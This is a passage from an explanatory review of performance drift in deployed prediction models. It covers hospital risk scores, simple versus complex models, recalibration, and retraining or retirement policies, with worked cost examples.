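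The 91% can't be taken as an estimate of how many deployed systems degrade, because no organisation was using these models and nobody retrained them as they aged. The 128 pairs are also far from independent, since 26 of the 32 datasets cover airports or share prices. Share prices are especially hard for a random forest, which can't predict a price higher than any in its training data and so fails if the share keeps rising. Vela and colleagues don't say how large an increase in error they counted as degradation. On the other hand, they deliberately left out datasets with abrupt changes, which real systems encounter. Their results are good evidence that a model can fail without any warning in its inputs, but they don't show how often this happens.

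The seasonal pattern is the hardest to handle with a retirement rule. Suppose the incumbent's lead in the running example swings between 3 points and −1 point over each year, with an average of 1 point. The baseline is ahead for about 17 weeks a year. An operator who permanently retires the incumbent during those weeks will make about 520 more wrong decisions a year than one who keeps it. If the cases are seasonal, the operator should check whether the incumbent fell behind at the same time last year.

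### What hospitals have recorded

Hospitals have published some of the most detailed records of deployed models. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) examines two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) follows a model at Amsterdam UMC that predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) studies the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than 5 million patients.

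| Model | What it predicts | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACE+ (Vanderbilt), logistic regression | Return to hospital within 30 days | January 2018 to March 2022 | No trend for two and a half years, then a possible gradual change in the last year |
| VSAIL (Vanderbilt), random forest | Suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days | December 2019 to January 2022 | Sudden change: patients flagged per true case rose from 19 to 136 |
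| Blood-culture model (Amsterdam) | Positive blood culture | October 2021 to September 2022 | No change detected |
| CAN score (Veterans Health Administration), logistic regression | Hospital admission or death within 90 days | 2016 to 2021 | No significant change at first, then a drop in precision from about 18% to 14% around the start of the pandemic |

The three studies show how easily an operator can misread a decline in performance, but none of them scored a simpler baseline on the same patients, so they can't show whether any of the models should have been retired.

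VSAIL's results changed suddenly because, in February 2021, the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, few of whom were at risk. Among the original patients, it still flagged only 22 per true case. An operator who saw only the overall figure might have retired a model that worked about as well as ever for the patients it was built for.

The CAN score's decline also looks less serious given that the outcome it predicts became rarer. Kolla and colleagues describe the decline as performance drift and estimate that it added about 18,000 false positives, but the share of all veterans who were admitted or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Veterans whom the score placed in the top tenth for risk were 4.9 times as likely as the average veteran to be admitted or die in 2016, and 4.8 times as likely in 2020. The score therefore ranked veterans almost as well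 as before, and a simpler score that kept its own ranking ability would have lost precision at the same rate. This may also be why retraining the model without the variables that had shifted most did not reduce the decline.

The possible change in LACE+ is ambiguous for a different reason. In the last year, fewer patients returned to hospital than the model predicted. Davis and colleagues point out that this could mean the model had become miscalibrated or that the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions.

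Schinkel and colleagues plotted the Amsterdam model's monthly performance on control charts, and no month fell outside the limits, even though the model had never been trained on COVID-19 patients and the hospital saw 328 of them during the study. Doctors couldn't see the predictions, so the model could not influence the outcomes it was predicting. But the charts could have missed a serious decline. The study covered 3,035 patient visits, or about 250 a month, of which about 34 had positive cultures. With so few cases, the monthly AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05. It averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. Limits set at three standard errors would run from about 0.63 to 0.93. If the true AUROC had dropped to 0.70, about nine months in ten would still have been within those limits.

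### Calibration often fails first

A model's predicted risks can become too high or too low even while it ranks cases as well as before. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) compared four clinical AI systems before and after deployment in a large healthcare organisation. All four drifted in calibration, often before any detectable change in ranking. The declines were more closely linked to changes in how staff recorded data, such as missing or late inputs, than to changes in the patients. Missing and late inputs also gave an earlier warning than outcomes did. The study excluded systems that the organisation had retrained or adjusted, so its results describe models left unchanged after deployment.

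*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) shows that a ranking measure such as AUROC can miss a model's deterioration. The model was trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017, then used to predict which patients would need a hospital bed over the next six years. Its average AUROC in those years was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 in training. Yet its average error in predicting the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42, mostly between 2020 and 2022.

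Calibration drift doesn't always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium over several years. Ranking was stable for all three. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but this did not reduce the models' usefulness for clinical decisions. An operator should therefore compare the decisions that the incumbent and the baseline lead to at the thresholds staff use.

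### Insurance claims, missed appointments and language models

There is less evidence from outside clinical prediction, but it shows the same problems. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* (2026) tested a model on a year of later claims. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise a model is as it catches more of the true cases, was 0.881 in the first month and 0.777 over the full year. Part of the drop occurred because the share of claims that insurers denied fell from 45% to 33%. AUROC, which doesn't depend on that share, fell by only 0.035.

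In *From prediction to practice* (2026), a gradient-boosting model that predicted missed MRI appointments had an AUROC of 0.65 in validation but 0.61 in a 13-month silent test. The model's most important input was whether staff had left the reason for the appointment blank. Staff left it blank for 13–15% of appointments from 2015 to 2019, but later for only 5–6%. The paper partly attributes the lower score to such changes. Some of the drop could also come from picking the best of several models, because the winner's validation score tends to be too high by chance.

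The best-documented failures of language-model services are those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, and both followed changes the companies had made. A rented language model's performance can therefore change suddenly even if the cases it handles have not changed.

A fixed language model's performance can also vary over time. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* trained small models on radiology reports from 2017 and tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022, in 90-day windows. With standard training, a model with about 1 billion parameters had an average F1 score of 0.615, and its scores varied by about 16% of that average between windows. A version with 4 billion parameters did better, averaging 0.871 and varying by 7%, though some of the variation in both models is sampling noise.

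### Hand's argument for simple models

The best-known argument that simple models last longer comes from the statistician David Hand. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), he argues that most of the accuracy in a prediction problem comes from a few broad patterns, which a simple model can capture. A complex model gains a little more accuracy by fitting finer details. When the population changes, the broad patterns are more likely to survive than the details, so the complex model loses its advantage.

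His evidence for the first step comes from ten randomly chosen datasets. On each, he compared the best published result he could find with linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that separates two groups with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Linear discriminant analysis achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. The running example gives a similar result if 60% of cases have the same outcome. Always predicting that outcome would be 60% accurate, so the baseline, at 85% accuracy, achieves 25 of the incumbent's 28 points of improvement, or 89%.

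These percentages can make a large difference look small. On one of the ten datasets, the simple method got 91% of the improvement but made nearly six times as many errors as the best method (8.3% compared with 1.4%). Hand acknowledges this but argues that small differences in error rates may disappear once the problem changes.

He tested the second step on personal loans from a major UK bank, using data on 92,258 customers from 1993 to 1997. He built a linear rule and a decision tree from every second customer among the first 5,000, then applied both to the other customers, up to the 60,000th. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer.

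The loans ran for 24 months, so the bank would have had to wait two years after the 5,000th customer to learn how all the loans up to that point had turned out. By then it would have been dealing with roughly the 40,000th customer, so the tree's advantage would have started to fade just as the bank put the tree into use.

This comparison clearly shows how a complex model's best years can pass before the outcomes are known. It is only one example, though, and the tree learned from 2,500 customers, of whom perhaps 220 defaulted. A modern lender would have far more data and better methods. Stine wrote in a published reply, *Comment*, that he had expected someone with Hand's experience to offer many more examples of complex models failing. In *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted one critic's counterexample, a system for reading zip codes, but suggested that the data in that problem hardly change. His argument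 is therefore strongest where people's behaviour drives the outcomes, as in lending.

The tree's lead also faded, but the tree did not fall behind. This follows from Hand's argument if the fine details the complex model had learned stopped being useful. The model would become worse than the simple one only if those details became misleading. If the usual result is a tie, the choice of margin rule matters more than the speed of detection. Rule A, which requires proof that the baseline is better, would almost never retire an incumbent that had only lost its lead. Rule B, which accepts a baseline less than 1 point worse, usually would, given enough data.

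### Regression compared with machine learning

The longest direct comparison is evidence against Hand's argument. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions over the next nine years. Some were regressions and others were machine-learning models, including a random forest and a neural network.

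Seven models that predicted kidney injury ranked patients about as well at the end of the study period as at the start. All seven overestimated the risk, but the regressions' overestimates grew over time, while those of the machine-learning models stayed small and stable. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the share of patients who developed kidney injury fell steadily over the period, from 7.7% to 6.2%. The relationships between the inputs and kidney injury also changed, and this affected the simpler models more.

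*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on the same kidney-injury comparison, adds seven models that predict death within 30 days of admission. The random forest and neural network again drifted less than most of the regressions. The exception, a logistic regression with an L2 penalty (which discourages large weights), drifted about as little as the random forest.

That exception suggests that how long a model lasts may depend less on its simplicity than on whether it relies heavily on a few inputs. Ridge regression has the same kind of penalty, and in one of Vela and colleagues' examples it stayed accurate for several years on a dataset where the neural network broke down after one. Hand quotes the credit-scoring expert Bruce Hoadley, who similarly warned against letting any variable dominate a model. The missed-appointments model shows the risk, because its most important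 input changed. But a model with a penalty can still go out of date. When Vela and colleagues refitted a ridge regression to successive three-month periods of clinic data, the effect of patients' age on the prediction was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

Other comparisons have mixed results. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, reports calibration slopes from several studies. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means a model's predictions are too extreme. In a study of hospital readmissions, logistic regression had slopes of about 1 on later patients, while the tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. But in a study of deaths among dialysis patients, logistic regression had slopes as high as 1.57. These studies differ in their patients, sample sizes and tuning, so they don't show which type of model lasts longer.

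Simple scores can go out of date. EuroSCORE, a standard score for the risk of dying after heart surgery, overestimated deaths in Great Britain and Ireland by a growing margin between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, EuroSCORE II, as prone to the same problem.

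*Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery* compared EuroSCORE II with machine-learning models on the same UK operations. The models used the score's 18 inputs, were trained on the earliest 70% of the data, and were tested on the rest. The best models had an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.818 for EuroSCORE II, but were no better calibrated. The complex models therefore still discriminated slightly better on later patients, though they had the advantage of being trained on more recent British data.

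Many of these declines were gradual, which affects the choice of detector. Suppose the incumbent's lead in the running example shrinks steadily from 3 points to −1 point over two years instead of all at once. The 35/55 CUSUM, which is tuned to a sudden drop, would typically go off while the incumbent was still about 1.7 points ahead, more than ten months too early. The 50/55 CUSUM would go off about 23 weeks after the incumbent fell behind, compared with nine weeks for a sudden drop. That delay would still lead to about 100 extra wrong decisions, the same as for a sudden drop, because the deficit is tiny at first.

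### Simple rules that beat deployed systems

In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, the simple NEWS score ranked patients slightly better than the Epic Deterioration Index, and eCART beat both. The tools differed more in their false alarms. When each was set to catch about half of the deteriorations, 17.3% of eCART's alerts were correct, compared with 9.5% for NEWS and 6.3% for the Epic index.

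NEWS had a higher AUROC than the Epic index at all seven hospitals, by 0.012 to 0.057, but MEWS, an older points score, did worse than the Epic index at six of the seven. A hospital would probably have been right to keep the Epic index if it had chosen it over MEWS, but not if it had chosen it over NEWS. The choice of baseline can therefore matter as much as the choice between a simple model and a complex one.

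Three details make the result less certain. Two of the researchers receive royalties from a patent on eCART, and one of them also holds shares in a company connected with it. Staff could see the Epic scores during the study and may have acted on them, which can make a useful warning look like a false alarm, but Edelson and colleagues note that results were consistent between hospitals that sent alerts to nurses' phones and those that didn't. Finally, the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS in two earlier studies, at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt. Those studies defined deterioration differently, so they are not evidence that the index has declined.

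According to Yale New Haven Health's *New tool will help clinical staff intervene earlier* (2024), the hospitals replaced both the Epic index and the Rothman Index, another commercial score, with eCART in January 2024, nine months before the comparison was published. eCART has 97 inputs and the Rothman Index has 26, so the hospitals moved to a more complex system instead of switching to NEWS.

According to the Yale Daily News, the hospitals began the comparison because staff had responded inconsistently to the Rothman Index's alerts and Epic was offering its own index at no extra cost, not because they had measured a decline. Becker's Hospital Review's *How Yale New Haven Health uses eCART to support clinicians and patients* reports that eCART was still in use more than a year later, and that the hospitals had recorded a 13% relative fall in deaths, or 1.2 percentage points. Those figures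 imply a starting death rate of about 9%, so they probably cover a sicker group than the patients in the study, 2.1% of whom died. They are also weak evidence that eCART caused the fall, because there was no comparison group.

Google Flu Trends is a clearer case of a simple rule doing better. Repeating the latest official figure would have roughly halved the system's average error over its full run. But that average doesn't show whether Google's system was ever more accurate than the simple rule. Its high correlation with official figures in testing doesn't show this either, because a simple rule can also correlate highly when flu rises and falls smoothly.

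Unlike most baselines, the flu rule also used a new official figure every week, so it could not become outdated as a fixed formula can. The predictions of EuroSCORE, a fixed formula, became badly wrong. The flu rule's success is therefore better evidence for using fresh data than for using simple models.

### The missing evidence

None of these studies documents a deployed model that started ahead of a simpler baseline and later fell behind it. Showing this would require several years of results in which both models stay fixed and are scored on the same cases, and their predictions do not influence the outcomes. Hand's loan data come close, but the tree never fell behind and no bank was using it. The kidney-injury comparison covers nine years and seven models, but none was in use, and their ranking ability held up.

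This gap doesn't prove that such reversals are rare. Few organisations keep scoring a model they have rejected, and those that do have little reason to publish the results. The Vanderbilt, Amsterdam and Veterans Health Administration studies were careful and used real systems, but they had no baseline for comparison, so they could not have detected a reversal however accurately they measured decline.

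The Yale data could help fill the gap. They cover six scores on the same patients from March 2019 to November 2023, including the pandemic, but the main results combine the whole period into one figure per score. The data include 16,693 deteriorations, or nearly 900 a quarter, which is probably enough to show whether the AUROC difference of 0.02 between NEWS and the Epic index was there from the start or developed over time.

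## Whether reverting to a simpler model beats repairing the complex one

Comparing the incumbent only with the baseline leaves out the option of repairing the incumbent. In the running example, the incumbent has fallen from 88% accuracy to 84% and trails the baseline by 1 point. If retraining restored all 4 points, the incumbent would lead by 3 again, and retiring it instead would mean 30 more wrong decisions a week.

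People who favour repair argue that a decline in performance shows only that a model is out of date, not that it is the wrong kind of model. A complex model refitted to recent cases may outperform the baseline again, whereas a fixed points score doesn't change with new data. People who favour retirement reply that repairs cost money and may fail, and that the next change in the cases can undo them. Google repaired Google Flu Trends three times and still shut it down. The operator can also refit the baseline, usually with far fewer cases, so a fair comparison gives both models the new data.

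Suppose an unplanned retraining costs $20,000. A fully repaired incumbent would save $3,000 a week in errors compared with the baseline and cost $1,000 a week more to run, so the repair would pay for itself in 10 weeks. If the repair had only a 60% chance of working, and the operator retired the incumbent if it failed, a repaired incumbent would have to keep its advantage over the baseline for about 17 weeks for the retraining to break even on average. A partial repair that regained half of the lost accuracy, bringing the incumbent to 86%, would still save enough in errors to cover the extra running cost.

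### What recalibration can and cannot fix

Recalibration is the easiest repair, but it works only if the model still ranks cases well. Suppose a lender's model gives one group of mortgages a 1% chance of early repayment in a given month and another group a 4% chance. If interest rates fall and the true figures become 2% and 8%, the lender can double every stated risk and keep using the model. If both true figures become 2.5%, the scores no longer separate the groups by risk, and recalibration can't restore the distinction.

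*Which Loans, Not How Many* separates these two problems with the equation

true log-odds = α + β × model's log-odds

where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, α is the level and β is the slope. A change in α makes every stated risk too low or too high. A fall in β means that the true risks differ less between loans than the model's risks do. To test the slope, the method takes the number of early repayments in a month as given and checks only whether they came from the loans with high scores. A change in level alters how many loans repay early but, for a given number, not which ones, so it can't set off the slope test. Another test uses the number itself to track the level.

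The paper applies these tests to mortgages from Freddie Mac, a US company that buys home loans from lenders. It compares a gradient-boosting model retrained every January with a copy frozen in 2015. The table covers the 116 months from January 2016 to August 2025.

| | Retrained every January | Frozen in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| First level alarm | January 2018 | January 2018 |
| Months above the level alarm's threshold | 69 | 70 |
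| Test for a slope below a fixed limit | No alarm | No alarm |
| Test for any change in slope | Upward, August 2019 | Downward, April 2018 |
| Slope over the whole period (1 is ideal) | 0.95 | 0.77 |

Yearly retraining seems to have kept the slope close to 1, but it barely improved the level. A lender that retrained every January would still have needed to recalibrate between retrainings, and one that retired the model because of the level alarm would have discarded a model that a simple adjustment could fix.

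An operator can sometimes correct the slope too, by multiplying all the log-odds by the same number. This corrects the predicted risks without changing their ranking, but only if one number suits every group. In a copy frozen in 2003, the slope was 0.73 on the newest loans and 1.20 on the oldest. Any multiplier that corrected one group would have made the other worse, so that model needed retraining or replacing.

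In simulations with 4,000 loans a month, the version of the slope test that restarts automatically took a median of 45 months to detect a fall in slope from 1 to 0.55. A CUSUM on the scores took 16 months, but it raised an alarm in 81% of runs in which only the level had changed. An operator who used the CUSUM to decide on retirement would often retire a model that only needed recalibrating.

Simplicity did not protect the slope in this study. Of the six versions that the paper followed between 2004 and 2015, a logistic model simpler than the others was the only one to set off the fixed-limit test, in May 2007. (A low slope can also come from overconfident scores, so this doesn't show that the logistic model ranked loans worse.)

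### How cautiously to retrain

A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces. Sadeghian and colleagues designed a policy to guard against this, which retrains only if three conditions hold:

1. A drift detector has raised an alarm.
2. At least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels.
3. The model's accuracy has fallen by at least 5 points.

If the detector has raised an alarm but either of the other conditions fails, the policy alerts a human and keeps the current model.

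Each retrained version then goes through a two-stage trial (a canary). It first handles one case in five, until 300 of those cases have labels. It then handles every case until 600 have labels, while the old version keeps making predictions that aren't used. The policy rolls back to the old version if the new one is more than 3 points less accurate, if the new one does worse than always predicting the most common class, or if the inputs look corrupted. Otherwise, the new version takes over if it wins enough of the cases that only one version gets right (z of at least 1).

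The *cost ratio* is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of one wrong prediction. The $20,000 retraining above has a cost ratio of 200, because each error costs $100. Sadeghian and colleagues priced an alert at 5% of a retraining and a rollback at 20%. They scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus these costs, and compared the full policy with six others:

- never respond
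- retrain every 2,700 cases
- retrain at every detector alarm
- send alerts but never retrain
- retrain at every alarm, with the two-stage trial
- retrain at an alarm only if the expected gain exceeds the cost

The test used 13 data streams. Eight were real and covered electricity prices, flight delays, forest types, weather, poker hands and three sets of insect sensor readings. Sadeghian and colleagues made the other five by adding drift or corruption to real data. Labels arrived 800 cases late. They ran each policy that had a trial stage 30 times, sending different cases to the new version each time.

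At a cost ratio of 1, retraining on a schedule or at every alarm had the best score, or tied for it, on all 13 streams. This is unsurprising because a retraining is then penalised no more than a single error. But scheduled retraining also beat never responding on every stream except poker, which has almost no drift, and that is good evidence that repair often works.

On four of the 13 streams, the full policy beat never responding, scheduled retraining and alarm-triggered retraining, but only when the cost of a retraining, measured in errors, fell within a limited range. On the forest stream, it made about 19,700 more errors than scheduled retraining but saved the equivalent of 136 retrainings, so it beat scheduled retraining when a retraining cost more than about 145 errors. It made about 135,400 fewer errors than never responding, and its actions cost the equivalent of 80 retrainings, so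 it beat never responding when a retraining cost less than about 1,700 errors. At $100 an error, that range is roughly $14,500 to $170,000 per retraining. The ranges for the other three streams began at between 41 and 237 errors and ended at between about 960 and 2,000. The remaining nine streams had either no such range or one that depended on the random run.

These figures don't carry over directly to other deployments. The forest stream drifted so much that the untouched model was right on only about 41% of cases, compared with 69% for alarm-triggered retraining. A repair that recovers 4 points, as in the running example, offers far less benefit. The policy that weighs expected gain against cost beat the full policy on 10 of the 13 streams at cost ratios of 1 and 10, but the full policy led on five streams at each of the ratios 100 and 1,000.

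### Why the trial stage did harm

Removing the trial, and therefore any chance of a rollback, raised the full policy's score on 11 of the 13 streams at a cost ratio of 1, lowered it on one, and made no difference on the poker data. The trial rejected too many good models. If two versions disagree in correctness on 10% of cases, a new version that is truly 1 point better passes the final 600-case check less than half the time. Without the trial, the policy also retrained more often (99 times instead of about 61 on the forest stream), so the result could reverse if retraining were expensive.

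*When to Retrain* also found that simple schedules do well. In tests on artificial data, with models that don't learn between retrainings, scheduled retraining beat two kinds of triggered retraining by 8.6 points of accuracy after abrupt drift and by 9.8 to 16 points during gradual drift. Triggered retraining won only when old patterns kept returning. One trigger, based on the error rate, used most of its retraining budget responding to noise before the drift began.

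Both studies support retraining regularly rather than waiting for strong evidence of drift. They are only indirectly relevant to retirement because their policies, like those of Regol and colleagues and of Hoffman and colleagues, cover only the choice between versions of one model.

### A simpler method on the flight data

Sadeghian and colleagues used a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that can grow as data arrive, in their main experiments. They repeated four of the policies on five streams with naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats each input as separate evidence. At a cost ratio of 1, the full policy and alarm-triggered retraining ranked in the same order with both methods on four of the five streams. On a stream of flight delays with corrupted inputs, the tree was right on 54.3% of cases under the full policy, and naive Bayes was right on 58.3%.

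On the same stream, a tree retrained at every alarm was also right on about 58.3% of cases, so changing the method and changing the repair policy helped about equally. This contradicts their claim that changing the method helped more than any policy in the study.

The tree did badly partly because it kept splitting the data by flight number, which has 6,585 values, leaving too few cases in each branch. Rolling back to an earlier tree would not have fixed this. Such a failure is a reason to switch to a simpler model, although the operator could also have tried leaving flight number out of the tree.

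### A controller with seven actions

An operator has options besides retraining and doing nothing. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses among seven actions. They used simulations to estimate how much each action would reduce the error rate 150 steps later.

| Action | Cost in units | Error reduction if the inputs change | Error reduction if the link between inputs and outcomes changes |
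|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recalibrate | 0.2 | 3.5 points | 2 points |
| Adapt to recent unlabelled cases | 1 | 7 points | 3 points |
| Request labels | 0.05 per label | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Retrain | 12 | 8.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Restore an earlier version | 1.5 | 4 points | 6 points |
| Pass some cases to a human | 0.3 | 5.5 points | 6.5 points |

The controller can request up to 3,000 labels in total. It must wait 800 steps between retrainings and 400 between rollbacks. It calculates an upper bound on the error rate from a random sample of recent cases, and this bound is meant to hold at all times. While the bound is at or below 20%, the controller chooses among the first four actions in the table. If the bound is higher, it immediately passes cases to a human and schedules a rollback, or a retraining if the last rollback was too recent.

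Lamaakal and colleagues tested it on tissue images from different hospitals, pictures in different styles, and an artificial image stream. The table gives the hospital results. A violation is a step at which the true error rate exceeds 20%. Recovery time is the number of steps from the start of drift until the rate returns to 20% or less.

| Method | Total cost | Violations | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
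| Full controller | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |
| Controller without the upper bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |

The full controller had one violation on the picture stream and none on the artificial one, but this is weak evidence that it works. The counts don't fit the definitions, because a system that takes 62 steps to recover has been above 20% for 62 steps, which should count as 62 violations, not zero. The upper bound also looks too loose to work as described. With 64 labels, the most the controller requests at one step, the allowance for sampling noise is at least 30 points. Unless the controller pooled labels from many steps, the bound would exceed 20% even if the model made no mistakes, and the controller would always pass cases to a human.

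The controller's order of responses is still sensible, because it starts with an inexpensive protective step that gives the operator time for a slower repair. In the simulations, when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, restoring an earlier version brought more than half the benefit of retraining at an eighth of the cost. The controller cannot switch to a simpler model, but a baseline could serve as the protective step and, unlike a human, could handle every case.

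### When retraining is unsafe

Retraining can make matters worse when the inputs are corrupted. Suppose a supplier starts sending incomes in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. A model retrained on those figures may work while the fault lasts, then fail again when the supplier corrects it. The operator would do better to use the baseline until the feed is working, as long as the baseline doesn't rely on the same feed.

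The tests by Sadeghian and colleagues don't confirm this danger. On flight data with hard-to-spot corruption, their input check caught only 0.5% of the corrupted cases, yet retraining at every alarm still scored about 25,800 higher than the full policy, a gap equal to nearly 5% of all cases. But the corruption was permanent, so adapting to it was the right response. The result is weak evidence about faults that will soon be fixed.

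Retraining is also risky when there are few labels. Sadeghian and colleagues say the full policy did poorly on the flight data partly because its training sets were smaller, with between 1,890 and 2,289 labelled cases instead of 2,700. An operator who gets 100 labels a week would need 27 weeks to collect 2,700, and the oldest might be out of date by then. A fixed points score avoids this wait because it needs no new training data.

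If drift is frequent, the pattern may change again before a cautious repair is finished. Under the full policy, collecting enough labels to retrain takes about 2,690 cases, and the two trial stages take another 2,300 and 1,400. The total of 6,390 is more than six weeks of cases in the running example. On an artificial stream where the pattern reversed every 2,253 cases, the full policy did worse than never responding in 25 of 30 runs. Retraining at every alarm did better than never responding, so frequent drift seems to count more against slow repair than against repair in general. A baseline is most useful here if its accuracy stays steady while the patterns change.

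### Temporary fallback or permanent retirement

An operator can switch to the baseline while repairing the complex model, then switch back if the repair works. On one artificial stream in the study by Sadeghian and colleagues, a burst of corruption came shortly before a severe drift. Even under the full policy, the model in use did worse than a rule that always predicts the most common class over about 9,000 of the 45,312 cases. Switching to that rule could have helped for up to a fifth of the stream, although late labels would have delayed the switch.

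A temporary switch may not be worthwhile if the decline is small. In the running example, using the baseline during a 6.4-week repair avoids 64 errors, worth $6,400. The incumbent still has to run in shadow, so the operator saves nothing on running costs. Switching there and back is therefore worthwhile only if each switch costs less than $3,200. If the incumbent had fallen 10 points behind, the baseline would avoid 640 errors, and each switch could cost up to $32,000.

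The fallback should end when its cause ends, not after a fixed time. Sadeghian and colleagues compared two ways to end the pause in retraining that follows a rollback. Accuracy averaged 67.0% when the pause ended once the inputs were clean, and 62.5% when it always lasted 5,000 cases. They designed the data stream for this comparison after an earlier test had found no difference, so the result shows that a fixed pause can lower accuracy but not how often it will.

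Before the incumbent returns to service, the operator should test the repaired version against the baseline. The trial used by Sadeghian and colleagues compares each new version with the previous one, and its only other requirement is that the new version do at least as well as always predicting the most common class. A new version could pass this trial and still do worse than a points score. Using the baseline as the minimum standard would prevent this and also guard against bio-creep. For a fully repaired version, Rule C's test for a lead of more than 1 point would again take about 1,500 cases.

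The operator should set a maximum number of repair attempts before the first one begins, and make the complex model's retirement permanent if they all fail. Without a limit, the model's team can always propose another repair, and each attempt is another chance to pass the test by luck.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would run four models on the same live cases for several years: the incumbent left alone, the incumbent repaired under a policy written in advance, the baseline left alone, and the baseline refitted on a schedule. Researchers would record each repair's cost and duration. They would also need to use outcomes that the deployed model can't influence, or to assign its advice at random. Retirement would be the better policy if, after the incumbent fell behind, the refitted baseline usually cost less in total than the repaired incumbent.

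Estimating the repair success rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 independent declines in performance. A single system would provide only a few, and many organisations would therefore have to pool their records.

An easier first step would be to rerun the 13 public and artificial streams with one more policy, which would switch to naive Bayes whenever it did better than the tree on recent labelled cases and switch back only after a retrained tree had beaten it. This would show at which retraining costs the simpler model beats repair on those streams, but not how often deployed systems face such costs.
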